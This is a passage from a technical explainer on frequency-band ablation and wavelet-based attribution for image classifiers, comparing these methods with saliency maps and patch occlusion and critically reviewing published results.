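The link with adversarial robustness was less clear. Among networks with adversarial training, the three properties explained 66% of the variation in accuracy under attack, but the networks with *wider* channels were more robust. This group contained at most ten versions of one ResNet-50, and three unrelated properties would explain, on average, a third of the variation among ten networks by chance. With a weaker, more common attack, the correlation with width was no longer significant.

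They nevertheless suggested that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* tested a related idea by steering networks towards the octave from 28 to 56 cycles, the supposed human channel. In 30% or 50% of the training images, the researchers scrambled the phases outside the chosen range but kept the amplitudes. Steering networks towards the human channel didn't make them more robust and sometimes made them less so, while steering towards low frequencies made them modestly more robust.

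A later analysis of the same human answers also found a narrow channel, but placed it about an octave lower. Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues (2026), in *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*, used a different model and found a channel 1.5 octaves wide, centred near 19 cycles per image. The labels of the noise bands may partly explain the difference. The 2023 supplement places the highest band at 112 to 224 cycles, but a 224-pixel image has no frequencies above 112 cycles along either axis. If the lower position is right, the steering experiment targeted frequencies about an octave too high.

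In *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers*, Peiris, Patel and Murray (2026) repeated the masking test with 18 networks and all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The channels were about two octaves wide on average, narrower than any in the 2023 study. They also tested ideal observers, mathematical models that make the best possible use of the available information. These were most sensitive to noise at the lowest frequencies and became steadily less sensitive as frequency rose. The networks' channels therefore don't simply reflect where the useful information lies.

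Sensitivity to noise in a band differs from reliance on that band. Adding noise measures only the weight a classifier gives the band, while the effect of deleting the band also depends on how strong it is in the image, so the two tests can rank bands differently. Subramanian and colleagues note that filtering and noise also give different results in people.

A strong response to noise also doesn't mean that the noise disrupts recognition. In the 2026 study, ten people looked at noise and noisy photographs in a brain scanner. A visual area important for recognising objects responded to noise across about five octaves, but only noise within about two octaves made it hard to tell from its activity which photograph the person was seeing.

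### Control experiments

To test whether a band matters more than an equally large change elsewhere, experimenters use random masks, which delete randomly chosen waves from the whole spectrum until the mean squared error matches that of deleting the band. They use several masks because the lowest frequencies hold so much of the power that the result depends heavily on which of them a mask deletes.

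Suppose deleting the band changes 30% of the predictions, while 20 random masks each change between 8% and 17%. Then the size of the distortion alone can't explain the band's effect. But subtracting the random masks' average wouldn't give the classifier's reliance on the band, because those masks also delete evidence that the classifier uses.

An untrained network with the same architecture gives another baseline. Its accuracy is near chance whichever band is removed, so the comparison uses how often its predictions on the filtered and original images agree. If this agreement drops in the same pattern as for the trained network, the architecture and the strength of each band may explain the pattern without anything the trained network learned. This works only if the untrained network doesn't predict the same class for nearly every image.

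Repeating the test with different replacements for the removed band helps to identify particular artefacts. Zeros lower the image's contrast, while noise or coefficients from another image largely preserve it. If all three replacements change many predictions for one band and few for another, lost contrast is unlikely to be the cause. If only zeros have a large effect, lost contrast or ringing is a more likely cause, but the classifier may also be using the amount of detail in the band, which the other two replacements preserve.

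The clearest control is to train a classifier on a known feature. One can add a faint pattern between 40 and 50 cycles per image to a random half of a set of photographs and train a network to detect it. The other bands then contain no information about the label. If the network has learned the task well, removing the band with the pattern should reduce its accuracy to chance, and any predictions that change when a different band is removed show how much the filter itself disrupts the network.

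## Comparison with saliency maps and patch occlusion

Saliency maps and patch occlusion divide an image by position, whereas frequency-band ablation divides it by frequency. The three methods can therefore produce very different results for the same classifier, even when each works as intended.

A typical saliency map is computed from the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. The table compares such a map with patch occlusion and frequency-band ablation for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

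| | Gradient saliency map | Patch occlusion | Band removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it alters | Nothing | One region, at all frequencies | One range of frequencies, across the whole image |
| What it reports | A score for each pixel | A change in output for each region | A change in output for each band |
| Needs gradients | Yes | No | No |
| Cost per image | One forward and one backward pass | 50 forward passes for a grid of 49 patches | 11 forward passes for ten bands |
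| Typical failure | Scores near zero where the output has levelled off, and grain caused by the architecture | Misses evidence spread over the whole image | Gives no location, and misses evidence spread over many bands |

A grey patch makes an image unlike the training data, as a missing band does. Someone who can only send images to a classifier and read its outputs, for example through an online service, has no direct access to gradients and needs to use patch occlusion or frequency-band ablation.

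Patch occlusion requires a lot of computation when the patches overlap. Sliding a 32-pixel patch across the image in steps of 8 pixels takes 625 positions. *Saliency strikes back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) timed several methods on 100 ImageNet photographs with one graphics card. Plain gradient maps took 0.78 seconds for the whole set, and patch occlusion took 368 seconds, about 470 times as long. RISE, which covers many random regions at once and averages the results, took 626 seconds.

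It is unclear whether patch occlusion ranks pixels better than saliency maps do. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) tested several methods on 100 ImageNet classes by removing pixels in order of their scores. RISE and patch occlusion generally did best with at most a fifth of the pixels removed. Muzellec and colleagues used a score that rewards a map if restoring its top pixels to a blank image quickly raises the class probability and deleting them quickly lowers it. Patch occlusion scored 0.17, slightly below the plain gradient's 0.18 and well below the 0.34 of the best method that uses only predictions. Both tests delete pixels, so neither measures evidence that belongs to a range of frequencies.

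### A badge and a faint texture

One classifier might recognise taxis by a 16-pixel-wide badge on the door, and another by a faint weave pattern that repeats 40 times across the whole image. The camera that took most of the taxi photographs left this pattern.

Suppose that in both cases this evidence adds 4.9 to the margin for "taxi" and the rest of the image contributes −2, for a margin of 2.9. The badge fits inside one of the 49 patches, but the evidence from its outline and lettering is divided equally among seven octave bands. The evidence from the weave is all in one band, from 32 to 64 cycles per image, and is divided equally among the 49 patches. If covering and filtering have no side effects, the margins are as follows:

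| Test | Badge classifier | Texture classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Cover the patch with the badge | −2.0 | 2.8 |
| Cover any other patch | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Remove the band from 32 to 64 cycles | 2.2 | −2.0 |
| Remove any other band | 2.2 | 2.9 |

Patch occlusion finds the badge immediately but gives only a faint, even map for the weave, which band removal does find. For the badge classifier, removing any single band leaves the prediction unchanged, so the importance profile is flat at zero even though one small object determines the class. Recording the margin would show that it drops by 0.7 whichever band is removed, which suggests a sharp detail but doesn't show where it is.

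A gradient map would highlight the badge, unless the score had levelled off. For the texture classifier, the map would show faint, fine stripes across the whole image, which a viewer could easily mistake for noise.

Covering many patches at once helps detect the texture. Greying any 30 of the 49 patches changes the prediction, because only 1.9 of the original 4.9 remains. The experimenter then knows that the evidence is spread out, but not whether it is a weave, a colour cast or a large shape. The classifier in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* is a real example, as it identifies image generators from fine detail. A classifier may also use a badge and a texture together, so it is worth running both tests.

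### The same sum, grouped in two ways

For a linear classifier, the relation between the methods is exact. Its score is a weighted sum of the pixels,

$$s(x)=c+\sum_{m,n}w[m,n]\,x[m,n],$$

where $c$ is a constant and the weight $w[m,n]$ is also the gradient of the score at that pixel. Setting a patch to zero lowers the score by the sum of $w[m,n]\,x[m,n]$ over the patch. Researchers call this product gradient times input.

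Removing band $b$ subtracts the image made of that band's waves alone, which is

$$d_b[m,n]=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{(p,q)\in b}X[p,q]\,e^{2\pi i(pm/M+qn/N)}.$$

The score therefore falls by $\sum w[m,n]\,d_b[m,n]$. We can insert the formula for $d_b$ and add up over the pixels first. That inner sum is the complex conjugate of $W[p,q]$, the Fourier transform of the weights, so

$$s(x)-s\big(x^{(-b)}\big)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{(p,q)\in b}\overline{W[p,q]}\,X[p,q]=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{(p,q)\in b}|W[p,q]|\,|X[p,q]|\cos\big(\theta_X-\theta_W\big),$$

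where $\theta_X$ and $\theta_W$ are the phases of the wave in the image and in the weights. The imaginary parts cancel because the band contains both coefficients of every wave. The right-hand side is the band's gradient times input in the Fourier domain. One gets the same result by multiplying the real and imaginary parts of each coefficient by the gradient with respect to that part and adding the products.

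A wave counts toward the class if it is strong in the image, has a large weight, and lines up with the matching wave in the weights. It contributes nothing if it is a quarter of a cycle out of line, and it counts against the class if it is half a cycle out.

The score changes from occluding patches that cover the whole image add up to $s(x)-c$, as do the changes from removing bands that cover the whole spectrum, including the zero frequency. But a full set of patch results doesn't determine the band results, because each patch result combines all the frequencies in that region.

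### Where the gradient estimate fails

A neural network is not linear, so the gradient gives only the first term of a longer expression:

$$s(x)-s(x-d_b)=\nabla s(x)\cdot d_b-\tfrac12\,d_b^{\mathsf T}\,\mathbf{H}\,d_b+\dots$$

The matrix $\mathbf{H}$ describes how the gradient changes from one image to a nearby one. The first term is the linear result with the Fourier transform of the gradient in place of $W$, and one backward pass is enough to compute it for every band. The second term grows with the square of the band's strength, so the estimate is better for narrow, weak bands than for the low frequencies, which hold most of a photograph's power.

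Saturation can make the gradient estimate far too small. In the earlier two-class example, a lead of 12 in the raw scores gave a probability of 0.999994. If one band supplies 10 of that lead, removing it leaves a lead of 2 and lowers the probability to 0.881, a fall of 0.119. The gradient estimate of the fall is 0.00006, about 1,900 times too small, because small changes around a lead of 12 barely affect the probability.

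Using the raw score instead of the probability fixes this example, but the same thing can happen inside the network. For example, a unit might add up the evidence from one band and cap its output at 1. If the band supplies 3, weakening it slightly leaves the output at 1, so the gradient is zero. Deleting the band lowers the output to 0.

Integrated gradients reduce this problem. The method starts from a baseline such as a blank image, moves to the real image in small steps and averages the gradient along the way. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the image and the baseline. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 afterwards, so the band's score is $\tfrac13\times3=1$, which is correct.

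Integrated gradients and band removal give different results when bands are redundant. If two bands each contribute 1 to a unit whose output is capped at 1, removing either band alone doesn't change the output. Integrated gradients assign 0.5 to each band, which is also its Shapley value.

A quick way to check the gradient estimate is to multiply a band by 0.9 and compare the change in the score with a tenth of the estimate. If the two match but deleting the whole band changes the score by a very different amount from the full estimate, the score depends nonlinearly on the band's amplitude.

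### How patches blur frequencies and bands blur positions

Covering a patch multiplies the image by a mask, and multiplication in the image corresponds to convolution in the spectrum, which spreads each frequency over its neighbours. Along one axis, a patch $L$ pixels wide in an image $M$ pixels wide has the spectrum

$$|R[p]|=\left|\frac{\sin(\pi pL/M)}{\sin(\pi p/M)}\right|,$$

which first reaches zero at $p=M/L$. For a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image, that is 7 cycles per image. Cut down to such a patch, a wave of 40 cycles spreads mainly over the range from 33 to 47.

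In a 224-pixel-wide image, frequencies less than about 7 cycles per image apart are hard to tell apart within a 32-pixel patch. For example, a wave of 40 cycles repeats 5.7 times across the patch and a wave of 43 cycles repeats 6.1 times, so they look almost the same. Patches of 8 pixels locate evidence more precisely but can't separate frequencies less than 28 cycles apart. Increasing the patch size to 112 pixels makes it possible to separate frequencies 2 cycles apart, but divides the image into only four parts.

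Bands have the reverse problem, because every wave covers the whole image and so removing a band can change any pixel. The narrower the band, the farther the change spreads around a small detail. Removing a band 32 cycles wide changes the picture mostly within about 7 pixels of the detail, while removing one 4 cycles wide spreads the change over about 56 pixels. Wavelets, which *One Wave To Explain Them All* uses for its explanations, are a compromise between patches and bands.

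Liu and colleagues favor removing frequencies for a different reason. They argue that setting a Fourier coefficient to zero truly removes a feature, whereas setting a pixel to zero adds a new signal, a pulse that cancels the pixel's value. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because deleting a wave also means adding its exact opposite, and both operations set one number to zero in a complete description of the image. The practical difference is that a one-pixel pulse has equal strength at all frequencies, so deleting scattered pixels disturbs the entire spectrum.

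### Comparisons on time series and sound

The clearest direct comparisons come from time series, where one can ask which moments or which frequencies matter to the classifier.

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, built a classifier whose workings they knew completely. Each input was a single cosine wave, with frequencies centred on 1 Hz (one cycle per second) in one class and 4 Hz in the other. The network had two filters, one that passed frequencies below 2.5 Hz and one that passed those above. It set negative values to zero and averaged each filter's output over time, so each average was large only for the class whose frequencies that filter passed.

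When Kechris and colleagues calculated integrated gradients over time, the map highlighted points at regular intervals, which made it hard to see what the network was doing. Their map over frequencies had a single peak, at 1 Hz for one example and 4 Hz for the other. They also proved that a wave of amplitude $a$, passing through a filter that multiplies it by $b$, receives a score of $ab/\pi$, which is the filter's entire output. Deleting the wave would reduce the output to zero, so band removal would give the same score.

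The time map and the frequency map use the same gradients. The network's output depends on a pattern that no single moment contains, and grouping the gradients by frequency makes that pattern visible. The texture classifier relies on the same kind of pattern, but in two dimensions.

Kechris and colleagues also tested a network that estimates heart rate from a light sensor worn on the wrist. They deleted either the highest-scoring frequencies or the highest-scoring moments and measured how much the estimate changed, in beats per minute, on average across 15 people.

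| Share deleted | Top frequencies | Top moments | Random frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 66.4 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| 25% | 133.6 | 50.9 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 127.1 | 104.8 | 68.3 |

Deleting the top 3% of moments had barely more effect than deleting a random 3% of frequencies. Part of the gap between deleting top frequencies and deleting top moments comes from the signal itself. A clean pulse consists mostly of two waves, one at the heart rate and one at twice that rate, so a few frequencies can hold most of the signal while 3% of the moments hold little of it. Deleting the strongest frequencies regardless of their scores would have been a useful control for this.

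The frequency maps also helped diagnose errors. In one recording where the estimate was wrong by 26.8 beats per minute, the highlighted frequencies came from interference rather than the heart.

These gradient methods estimate the effect of removing a frequency without removing it. *FreqRISE* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2025) masks frequencies and records the result, which is closer to band removal. Kechris and colleagues compared this masking with integrated gradients over frequencies on recordings of spoken digits, using a score on which lower is better. Masking did slightly better on both tasks, scoring 0.160 against 0.19 for recognising the digit and 0.416 against 0.446 for recognising the speaker's gender.

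In a study of sound localisation, Kang and colleagues compared each frequency's gradient with the effect of removing that frequency. Their networks receive four numbers for each of 129 frequencies, the real and imaginary parts of the signal at two microphones. For each frequency, they averaged the size of the gradient with respect to those four numbers over the test set. This average had a correlation of 0.94 with the increase in error when the frequency was removed.

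This is good evidence that gradients can identify the frequencies whose removal does the most harm. It doesn't show that they predict the size of the harm, because a correlation can be close to 1 even if every estimate is ten times too small. Deleting one frequency out of 129 is a small change, for which a first-order estimate should work well. The result may not extend to removing an octave from a photograph, or to a class probability that has levelled off.

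The growth in error also correlated with the strength of the signal at each frequency (0.69). The linear formula predicts this, since a strong wave contributes more than a weak one with the same weight.

Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed (2026), in *FREQuency ATTribution*, benchmarked FreqATT, a method that explains time-series networks by occluding frequencies. After finding the relevant frequencies, it either filters the signal or marks the relevant parts of the input. It performed strongly across a wide range of metrics, especially when the researchers applied a conventional attribution method to the filtered signal.

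That combination suggests that frequency and position provide complementary information. However, the conventional method then explains the network's response to the filtered signal, which may differ from its response to the original.

### Little direct evidence for images

The results for time series may not carry over to images. Kechris and colleagues point out that objects in a picture hide one another, so a pixel usually belongs to one object, while in a heart-rate recording the pulse and the interference add together at every moment. Pixel maps should therefore work better for pictures than moment-by-moment maps do for signals. But shading, surface texture, camera noise and compression artifacts also add together within a pixel, so an image behaves much like a time series for a classifier that relies on them.

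Few studies compare these methods directly on images. Liu and colleagues compared their ranking of individual frequencies with pixel rankings from methods including integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a network's last layers. They deleted features in order of score and recorded the classifier's confidence. The frequency ranking separated important from unimportant features much better than the pixel rankings did. With integrated gradients, confidence changed in almost the same way whether they deleted the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring pixels first.

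The comparison favours frequencies. As calculated earlier, the lowest 4% of frequencies can hold about 68% of a photograph's power, while a random 4% of the pixels hold about 4%. A picture can stay recognisable, though blurred, after most of its frequencies are deleted, but deleting most of its pixels leaves only scattered dots. The classifier's higher confidence in the blurred picture therefore comes partly from how compactly the Fourier transform describes photographs, however good or bad the ranking is.

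Liu and colleagues also found that high-scoring frequencies were more concentrated within a class than high-scoring pixels. One likely reason is that moving an object changes the phases of its frequency components but barely changes their amplitudes, so the same frequencies can matter wherever the object is. Averaging frequency importance over many photographs can therefore still give a meaningful profile, while averaging their saliency maps mostly gives a blur around the centre.

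A medical example is closer to the imagined texture classifier. *Spectral Occlusion* (Schmeisser, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for features that overlap or spread across an image, such as the colours and textures of skin lesions. The method combines a conventional map of regions with changes to the image's spectrum. It outperformed established methods by an average of 0.38 on a measure called explanation sensitivity. This result supports using both kinds of explanation, but a better score doesn't establish that the method found the features the classifier used.

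The planted-pattern control described earlier would be more convincing. An experimenter could train one network to detect an added weave and another to detect an added badge, then apply all three methods to both. The margins in the taxi example are predictions for that experiment. Real networks may give different margins, for instance if a patch edge resembles part of the badge.

### The frequencies in a map are not the frequencies the classifier uses

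It is tempting to skip the removal of bands and take the Fourier transform of a saliency map instead. Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, did this for more than 150 models. They averaged the spectra of the maps for each model and calculated

$$\Lambda=\sum_\omega \omega\,\bar E(\omega),$$

where $\bar E(\omega)$ is the share of the map's energy at frequency $\omega$. More accurate models had lower values, and transformers had somewhat lower values than convolutional networks of equal accuracy. Garity and colleagues concluded that better models rely more on low frequencies.

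That may be true, but the spectrum of a map is poor evidence for it. Take a linear classifier whose weights form a wave with 40 cycles, and an image that contains the same wave. The gradient-times-input map is

$$\cos^2\!\Big(\frac{2\pi\cdot40\,m}{M}\Big)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi\cdot80\,m}{M}\Big),$$

which contains 0 and 80 cycles but nothing at 40, the only frequency the classifier uses. Taking the absolute value of the gradient, as many saliency maps do, has a similar effect. The signed gradient does have a peak at 40 cycles, but in general it can also contain frequencies that the classifier would respond to and the image lacks.

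The map's spectrum also depends on where the evidence is. If a classifier relies on the tiny lettering on a badge, a smooth map has one bright spot over the badge. A spot 32 pixels wide consists mainly of frequencies below 7 cycles, while the lettering may be at 60 cycles or more. Patch occlusion always produces smooth maps like this, because the patch size limits how fine the map can be.

Liu and colleagues tested the shortcut on photographs. They transformed the scores from several pixel methods, ranked the frequencies by the magnitude of the result and deleted them in that order. The rankings were unstable, sometimes close to the ranking from Liu and colleagues' own frequency method and sometimes no better than a random order. The pixel scores and the important frequencies were therefore related, but too loosely for one to replace the other.

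A network's architecture can also add high frequencies to a saliency map. In 2023, Muzellec and colleagues found that gradient-based maps had more high-frequency power than maps from methods that use only predictions. They traced much of this power to max-pooling, in which a layer keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, and to striding, in which it skips positions. The gradient flows back only through the values the layer kept, which leaves a checkerboard pattern.

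An untrained ResNet-50 had similar jumps in the gradient's high-frequency power at its max-pooling layers. The network had learned nothing, so this part of the pattern can't be evidence of reliance. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced this high-frequency power.

Their remedy, FORGrad, removes the high frequencies from the gradient map and leaves the image and the network unchanged. For each combination of network and explanation method, they chose the cut-off that gave the best score on 1,280 photographs, then tested it on other photographs. On a ResNet-50, the score rose from 0.18 to 0.27 for the plain gradient, from 0.24 to 0.31 for integrated gradients and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image.

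Muzellec and colleagues regard the deleted part of the gradient as noise. As evidence, they used the gradient to predict how the output responds to small changes in the image, and found that filtering the gradient made the predictions only slightly worse. That result depends on which changes they tried. In a linear prediction like this, each frequency in the gradient acts only on the same frequency in the change, so a change without fine detail can't test whether the fine part of the gradient matters. Better scores after filtering mean that smoother maps rank pixels better, but the network could still rely on fine texture within the highlighted regions.

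Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, instead attribute the grain to real behaviour of networks with ReLU units, whose output can change abruptly between nearly identical images. On this view, smoothing the map would hide something true about the network. They trained otherwise identical networks with ReLU or a rounded version of it and measured the average frequency of the maps, much as Garity and colleagues did. The table gives their results for Imagenette, in units of one ten-thousandth.

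| Explanation method | Network with ReLU | Network with rounded ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0.202 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.205 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.196 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.177 |

Rounding the ReLU roughly halved the average frequency of the plain gradient, and the same trend appeared on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. This supports the view that abrupt changes in the output cause much of the grain. But the results in the ReLU network's column make it hard to infer frequency reliance from a map. Switching from the plain gradient to SmoothGrad lowered the average frequency by 27%, even though the network, and therefore the frequencies it used, stayed the same.

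Mehrpanah and colleagues also prove that, for data such as images in which neighbouring pixels are similar, abrupt changes in a network's output strengthen the highest spatial frequencies of its gradient. The theorem covers only those frequencies and may not hold near zero frequency. They take the result as a measure of reliance on high-frequency information, but they didn't test this by removing bands from the images. The experiment would be simple, since they already have pairs of networks that differ only in their activation function.

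In this literature, "frequency" can mean either spatial frequency or, as in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025), how rapidly the output varies as a pixel's value changes. The output has a high frequency in this second sense if it rises and falls many times while one pixel goes from black to white, whatever the picture looks like. The paper reports that fine spatial detail tends to be high-frequency in this sense too, but one can occur without the other.

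They show that taking the gradient amplifies these rapid variations, while adding noise to the image, as SmoothGrad does, suppresses them. For squared gradients and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the combined weight on frequency $\omega$ is

$$\omega^2\,e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2},$$

which peaks at $\omega=1/(2\sqrt2\,\pi\sigma)$. Doubling the noise therefore halves the frequency that the map emphasises. Two people who explain the same prediction with different noise levels can get contradictory maps, because each map reflects a different part of the network's behaviour. The paper proposes averaging over many noise levels, or choosing the level that matches the network best.

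Gradients can still give a quick estimate of an importance profile. The experimenter should transform the signed gradient before taking any absolute values, multiply each coefficient by the corresponding coefficient of the image's transform, as in the linear formula, and sum the products within each band. Deleting a few strong and a few weak bands then shows how far the estimates can be trusted for that classifier.

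## Methods that report both location and scale

A saliency map shows where a classifier's evidence is, and an importance profile shows how fine that evidence is. To get both for the same prediction, researchers usually represent the image with wavelets. A wavelet is a wave that covers only a small part of the image and is zero or nearly zero elsewhere. Each has a position and a scale, which is roughly its width.

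### Wavelets and octaves

The Haar wavelet, the simplest kind, compares neighbouring pixels. In a row of four pixels with the values 9, 7, 3 and 5, the two pairs have averages of 8 and 4 and half-differences of 1 and −1. Doing the same to the two averages gives an overall mean of 6 and a coarse difference of 2. The row is now described by these two numbers and the two fine differences, 1 and −1. No information is lost, because all four pixels can be recovered from these numbers. For example, the first pixel is 6 + 2 + 1 = 9 and the last is 6 − 2 − (−1) = 5.

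For an image, the transform turns each 2-by-2 block of pixels into one average and three differences, which measure horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. It then repeats the process on the half-sized image of averages. Five rounds turn one channel of a 224-pixel-wide image into the following coefficients.

| Level | Frequencies (cycles per image) | Grid of positions | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
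| 1 (finest) | 56 to 112 | 112 by 112 | 37,632 |
| 2 | 28 to 56 | 56 by 56 | 9,408 |
| 3 | 14 to 28 | 28 by 28 | 2,352 |
| 4 | 7 to 14 | 14 by 14 | 588 |
| 5 | 3.5 to 7 | 7 by 7 | 147 |
| Remaining averages | Below 3.5 | 7 by 7 | 49 |

Each level covers approximately one octave, a square ring around the centre of the spectrum. The boundaries are inexact because wavelets that span few pixels can't have a sharp cut-off in frequency. If stripes repeat 28 times across the image, an octave below the finest level's range, the finest Haar level still holds about 15% of their power. Smoother wavelets, such as the Daubechies family, separate the octaves better but cover more pixels.

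### The Wavelet Attribution Method

*One Wave To Explain Them All* introduced the Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM) in 2025. It has four steps:

1. Transform the image $x$ into wavelet coefficients $z=\mathcal W(x)$.
2. Rebuild the image from the coefficients, classify it, and compute the gradient of the class score with respect to each coefficient.
3. Make the result less grainy by applying either SmoothGrad, with its noisy copies of the image, or integrated gradients, with a path from a blank image.
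4. Arrange the scores of each level by position, which gives one map per level, and add them up to get the importance of the level.

With the path version, the scores are

$$\gamma=(z-z_0)\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_c\big(\mathcal W^{-1}(z_0+t(z-z_0))\big)}{\partial z}\,dt,$$

where $f_c$ is the score of class $c$ and $z_0$ holds the coefficients of the blank image. All the scores together add up to the difference between the class scores of the real image and the blank one. The paper restricts its proof of this to smooth wavelets, which excludes Haar. That seems unnecessary, because the inverse transform is linear for every wavelet.

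In one example, the maps for an elephant highlight the trunk and ears at several levels. The fine levels show skin texture, the middle levels show contours, and the coarse levels show broad edges. A pixel map would show the same regions without separating these features.

Summing the scores within each level gives something close to an importance profile. For a linear classifier, the sum is exactly how much the class score would fall if the level were set to zero. This holds only for signed scores that include each coefficient's strength. A sum of absolute gradients would favour the finest level because it has 256 times as many coefficients as level 5.

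WAM uses the same gradient information as a pixel map because, with the usual scaling of the wavelets, the gradient with respect to the wavelet coefficients is the wavelet transform of the pixel gradient. As with Fourier bands, the benefit comes from grouping this information differently.

### How WAM performed

The WAM evaluation used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. Insertion restores features to a blank image, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and averages the class probability over the steps. Deletion removes features from the photograph in the same order and averages the same probability, so a lower score is better. Faithfulness is the insertion score minus the deletion score. μ-Fidelity is the correlation, across random sets of features, between a set's total importance and the fall in class probability when that set is removed. The table averages the results over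 the four networks.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Faithfulness | μ-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.150 | 0.149 | 0.001 | 0.228 |
| SmoothGrad on pixels | 0.149 | 0.140 | 0.009 | 0.222 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.406 | 0.299 | 0.107 | 0.164 |
| WAM with noisy copies | 0.539 | 0.153 | 0.386 | 0.213 |
| WAM with path integration | 0.473 | 0.099 | 0.373 | 0.171 |

WAM's faithfulness is far higher, but for WAM the test restored and deleted wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. This favours WAM, just as the comparison by Liu and colleagues favoured Fourier coefficients over pixels. Integrated gradients on pixels and the path version of WAM use essentially the same averaged gradients, yet their faithfulness is 0.001 and 0.373 respectively, so most of the gap probably comes from what the test restores and deletes. WAM has no advantage in μ-Fidelity. Restoring the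 strongest coefficients first, regardless of their importance, would have been a useful control.

A test of location supports WAM more strongly. On 1,456 photographs with labelled objects, the researchers checked whether the highest point of each map lay inside the right object. For a ResNet, it did 60% of the time with either version of WAM, 48% with Grad-CAM and 43% with SmoothGrad.

Switching between Haar, Daubechies and a third family of wavelets left the insertion and deletion scores for images identical to eight decimal places. The paper presents this as evidence that the choice of wavelet doesn't matter. But deleting a Haar coefficient changes different pixels from deleting a Daubechies coefficient, so the scores should differ at least slightly. The match may mean that the test used the same wavelet each time.

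### Ordinary and robust networks

The researchers also used the path version to compare an ordinary ResNet with three adversarially trained ones. They normalised the importance of the levels for each image and averaged it over 1,000 photographs. The ordinary network relied more on fine levels, and the adversarially trained ones more on coarse levels. This agrees with the results that de Mijolla, Karantzas and their colleagues obtained with Fourier frequencies.

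Differences between networks' profiles are more informative than any one profile. When the researchers reset the layers of a trained ResNet-18 to their initial values, scores from the path version changed less than scores from the noisy-copy version. They attribute this to a preference for low frequencies that even random networks have. Another likely reason is that path integration multiplies each gradient by the strength of the coefficient, and coarse coefficients are the strongest in almost any photograph. A profile that leans towards coarse levels is therefore weak evidence of reliance until the experimenter compares it with an untrained network's profile.

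The project page, *Application cases of the Wavelet Attribution Method*, presents these sums as a direct estimate of reliance on each frequency range, without repeated filtering. But the sums are still estimates from gradients, and the published tests don't compare them with the effect of deleting a whole level. The two can differ when levels are redundant, as they can with Fourier bands. Deleting each of the five levels and the remaining averages in turn would check this with only six extra forward passes per image.

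An earlier method by WAM co-author Gabriel Kasmi and other colleagues does measure the effect. *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (2023) describes masking regions of the wavelet transform, rebuilding the image and classifying it again. The method needs no gradients, but it requires $N(K+2)$ altered images for $K$ regions and $N$ samples, so 64 regions and 32 samples would require 2,112 forward passes for one photograph.

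*One Wave To Explain Them All* also gives an example from aerial photography where both location and scale matter. A network recognised a solar panel in one image but missed the same panel in a less noisy image from another source. The wavelet maps suggested that the network had relied on noise at the finest scale, and the second image lacked this noise. Adding similar noise to the second image would test this explanation directly. Each scale in an aerial image corresponds to a size on the ground, so with pixels 20 cm wide, the finest level holds details of 20 to 40 cm.

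### ShearletX and artificial edges

An experimenter can also search for a small set of coefficients that preserves the prediction, as Karantzas and colleagues did with Fourier coefficients. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2023) did this with shearlets in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*. Shearlets are elongated wavelets that can point in many directions. Describing a long slanted edge takes many ordinary wavelets but only a few shearlets.

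Their method, ShearletX, gives each shearlet coefficient a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights $m$ to maximise

$$\mathbb E_u\big[q_c\big(\mathcal S^{-1}(m\odot\mathcal S(x)+(1-m)\odot u)\big)\big]-\lambda_1\lVert m\rVert_1-\lambda_2\lVert\mathcal S^{-1}(m\odot\mathcal S(x))\rVert_1.$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the shearlet transform, $q_c$ is the probability of the class, and $u$ is random noise that replaces the deleted coefficients. The first term rewards keeping the probability high, the second rewards using few coefficients, and the third removes blurred areas that the classifier doesn't need. The resulting image shows the edges, textures and smooth areas that remain.

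Kolek and colleagues wanted to avoid a problem with earlier masks. An unrestricted mask over pixels can cut new shapes into an image, and the classifier may respond to those shapes. In one example, such a mask drew an artificial barn. Kolek and colleagues therefore define explanation artefacts as edges that appear in the explanation but not in the original image, and measure them with a hallucination score:

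$$\text{HS}=\frac{\text{number of edge pixels only in the explanation}}{\text{number of edge pixels in the original image}}.$$

A shearlet mask provably can't create new edges in an idealised image with unlimited resolution. Shearlet coefficients shrink slowly at finer scales near a sharp edge and quickly in a smooth area, and multiplying them by weights between 0 and 1 can't slow the quick decay. Real images have a limited number of scales, so the result holds only approximately.

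In tests on 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-18, masks forced to be smooth created almost no artificial edges, ShearletX created somewhat more but still few, and unrestricted pixel masks created far more. For the amount of image information it kept, ShearletX preserved more of the class probability than the smooth masks did. For example, it could separate a harp from the child playing it.

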